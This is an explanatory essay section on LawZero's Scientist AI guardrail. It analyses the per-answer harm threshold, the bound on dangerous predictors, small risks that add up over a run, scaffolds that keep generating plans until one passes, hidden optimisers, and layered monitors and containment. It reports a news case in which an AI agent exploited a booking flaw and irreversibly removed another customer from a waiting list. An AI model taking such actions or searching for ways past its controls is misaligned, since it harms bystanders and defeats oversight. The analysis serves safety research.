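In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55 per cent chance that they will, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1 per cent, releasing the figure raises the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, so Δ is about 3.75. With α set at 0.1, the scaffold withholds the answer.

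If the chance of harm without an answer were already 29 per cent, Δ would be only 0.05, and the scaffold would release the answer. The rule limits the risk each answer adds, not the total risk. It also depends on silence being the safe choice. If the scaffold is adjusting a patient's ventilator, giving no instruction may be the most dangerous option, so an acting system needs a safe default action for such cases.

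### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail is only as good as Q's estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail over the whole deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a threshold A_safe, compared with never answering. They measure this increase with the ideal posterior, Pₙ, rather than the true probabilities, which nobody knows.

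They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. The theorem says that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous fraction within each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher.

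The difficult part is showing that both numbers are small. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine Q guarding a mental-health chatbot that could severely harm 100 users, and suppose that this would take 100 misjudged replies per user. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

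This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one predictor in 100 underestimates how much flattery harms lonely people, it might misjudge nearly all 10,000 replies for that reason. R_shell would then be close to 1 in 100. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training, which gives no reward for causing H. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if the features it selects for happen to be more common among them. If the dangerous fraction in some band rose from one in a trillion to one half, C_bad would be at least 500 billion, and the theorem would offer no protection even though it would still be true.

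Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained one, so researchers can't estimate the numbers by sampling networks at random. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

They also assume that Pₙ itself is safe behind the guardrail. With this assumption, a simpler result follows without C_bad or R_shell, because a predictor close enough to Pₙ is also safe. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before it gets that close.

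### A thousand small increases in risk

The guardrail checks one answer at a time, while A_safe applies to the whole deployment. Suppose α is 0.02 and a run contains 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.01. The guardrail releases them all. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10 and the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A risk of one in a million becomes about 2 per cent, and after 1,400 such answers it is about 55 per cent.

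The guardrail doesn't detect the change because it checks only whether one more answer would make the risk much worse than it already is at that point in the run. By the 500th answer, the risk is already about 148 in a million.

Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and state the safety of a whole run under Pₙ as a separate assumption. They suggest dividing A_safe among the answers as a budget, either by setting a fixed limit per answer or by adding up the increases as the run proceeds. This needs a rule for how the increases combine, which they leave to future work. If the increases add up and A_safe is 1, a run of 1,000 answers can allow an increase of 0.001 per answer.

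Fast wrappers would need much smaller limits. The medicine depot's script requests an order every minute, or 525,600 times a year, so a yearly budget of 1 would leave about two millionths per order. A trained predictor probably couldn't estimate changes in risk that precisely, so its errors would largely determine which orders the scaffold blocked. The operators could reserve the budget for orders that matter, but they would first have to identify those orders.

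Giving the guardrail the run's history helps when the danger comes from combining answers. If an earlier answer gave half of a dangerous recipe, releasing the other half would raise the risk sharply, and an accurate Q would detect this. The scaffold has to include the earlier answers in the context, because Q has no memory between questions.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem covers hidden goals and other coordinated errors in a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and any harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes. They also exclude the safety of agents built on the predictor, which matters most for a wrapper. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, also excludes the safety of such agents and describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

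An agent can produce the coordination that the theorem assumes is rare. Suppose Q misjudges one harmful plan in 1,000 as safe, and its errors follow no pattern. If a scaffold proposes one harmful plan by accident, the guardrail will almost certainly block it. But if the scaffold keeps generating new harmful plans until the guardrail accepts one, it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. The scaffold needn't intend any harm, because a search for the plan with the best predicted result will also keep proposing harmful plans if they tend to score well.

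The designers also have to describe H well enough to withstand such a search. Bengio and colleagues say that this alone would arguably solve the alignment problem. They add that an imperfect H is enough for their purposes, since it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. For the salvage company, however, the imperfections matter a great deal, because the script can still choose any harmful method that H fails to cover.

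The theorem also doesn't cover interacting predictors. If ten firms each use one and each keeps its total within an A_safe of 1, the log-odds of a shared harm could still rise by 10. The firms' forecasts could also drive one another to self-confirming values, as the two counterfactual oracles' forecasts did. Q can model what other predictors announce, but each scaffold controls only its own answers.

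### Critics of the line between predictor and agent

Douglas used the chess-move classifier to argue that the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. Later work by Fornasiere and colleagues comes closer to this view by treating agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and available actions. They accept that scaffolding can easily give goals to a model that only predicts text. They still claim that the goals should be in the scaffold, where people can inspect them, and not in Q.

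Critics also suspect that mistakes in the predictor's model of the world could produce something like a goal. Suppose nobody has recorded the landslides on a mountain road, so Q always rates the road as safe. A haulage script that relies on Q will send its lorries there every day, much as if it preferred that road. The theorem doesn't help, because the missing records make Pₙ wrong in the same way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish whether Pₙ accounts for the relevant dangers.

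An accurate answer can be dangerous even when the predictor has no goal. If someone asks how to cure a cancer, the plan most likely to succeed might begin with building a powerful AI agent to do the research. An accurate predictor would give that plan a high probability of success. Q only assigns probabilities to statements and doesn't write plans, but a scaffold can write a thousand plans and query Q about each one.

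LawZero's answer is the guardrail, which should block a plan if releasing it makes harm H more likely. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop users from asking what an expert would do in their position. LawZero concedes that training a model to be "neither sycophant nor schemer" does not make it a saint. Q can predict that a plan will violate a moral principle without having any motive to prevent it. The guardrail is a good answer as long as people have named the harm in advance.

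Others doubt that a system can learn cause and effect without acting and seeing the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run simulations and pass the results to Q as evidence. The dataset can also contain experiments people have already done. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, Q divides its probability between them and doesn't seek an experiment to decide between them. This protects its neutrality, but a system that learns by acting may well make discoveries faster. Critics add that if training for prediction needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra training might make accidental agency more likely.

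Q might also contain a hidden optimiser that gives sensible explanations while underestimating particular harms. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to make this difficult, because Q assigns a probability to each stated reason and these probabilities must be consistent with one another. They admit that Q might hold beliefs it can't express in words, in which case the argument depends on such optimisers being rare.

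### LawZero's work on agents since July

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how Scientist AI could fit into a complete acting system. The scaffold receives a goal and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. Q estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Code with fixed thresholds then allows the action, requires more checks or a person's approval, or switches to a safer alternative.

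Q is one of several controls. A separate layer limits the scaffold's permissions and network connections, and independent programs check whether it has the right target and the authority to act. Monitors receive copies of its actions through a one-way channel, which the scaffold can't use to influence them. These measures resemble the containment that Babcock and colleagues recommended ten years earlier, with a predictor added to judge consequences.

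The other controls matter in cases like one Lu and Bengio take from news reports. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. The man told it to undo this, but it couldn't. An accurate Q could have predicted that the other customer would lose their place, but the scaffold would have stopped the agent only if its designers had counted that loss as harm. A permission check in the booking system would have prevented the removal without any forecast.

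Lu and Bengio offer no theorem for the combined system, but they argue that partly independent controls can catch one another's failures. This argument is weaker when one agent can learn how all the controls work and search for an action that passes every one. The title of a 2026 paper on current agents, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, is a warning against assuming that forecasts of harm will be enough. In November 2026, Be Giant described Scientist AI as a system researchers were still building, so the design cannot yet be tested with a finished predictor.
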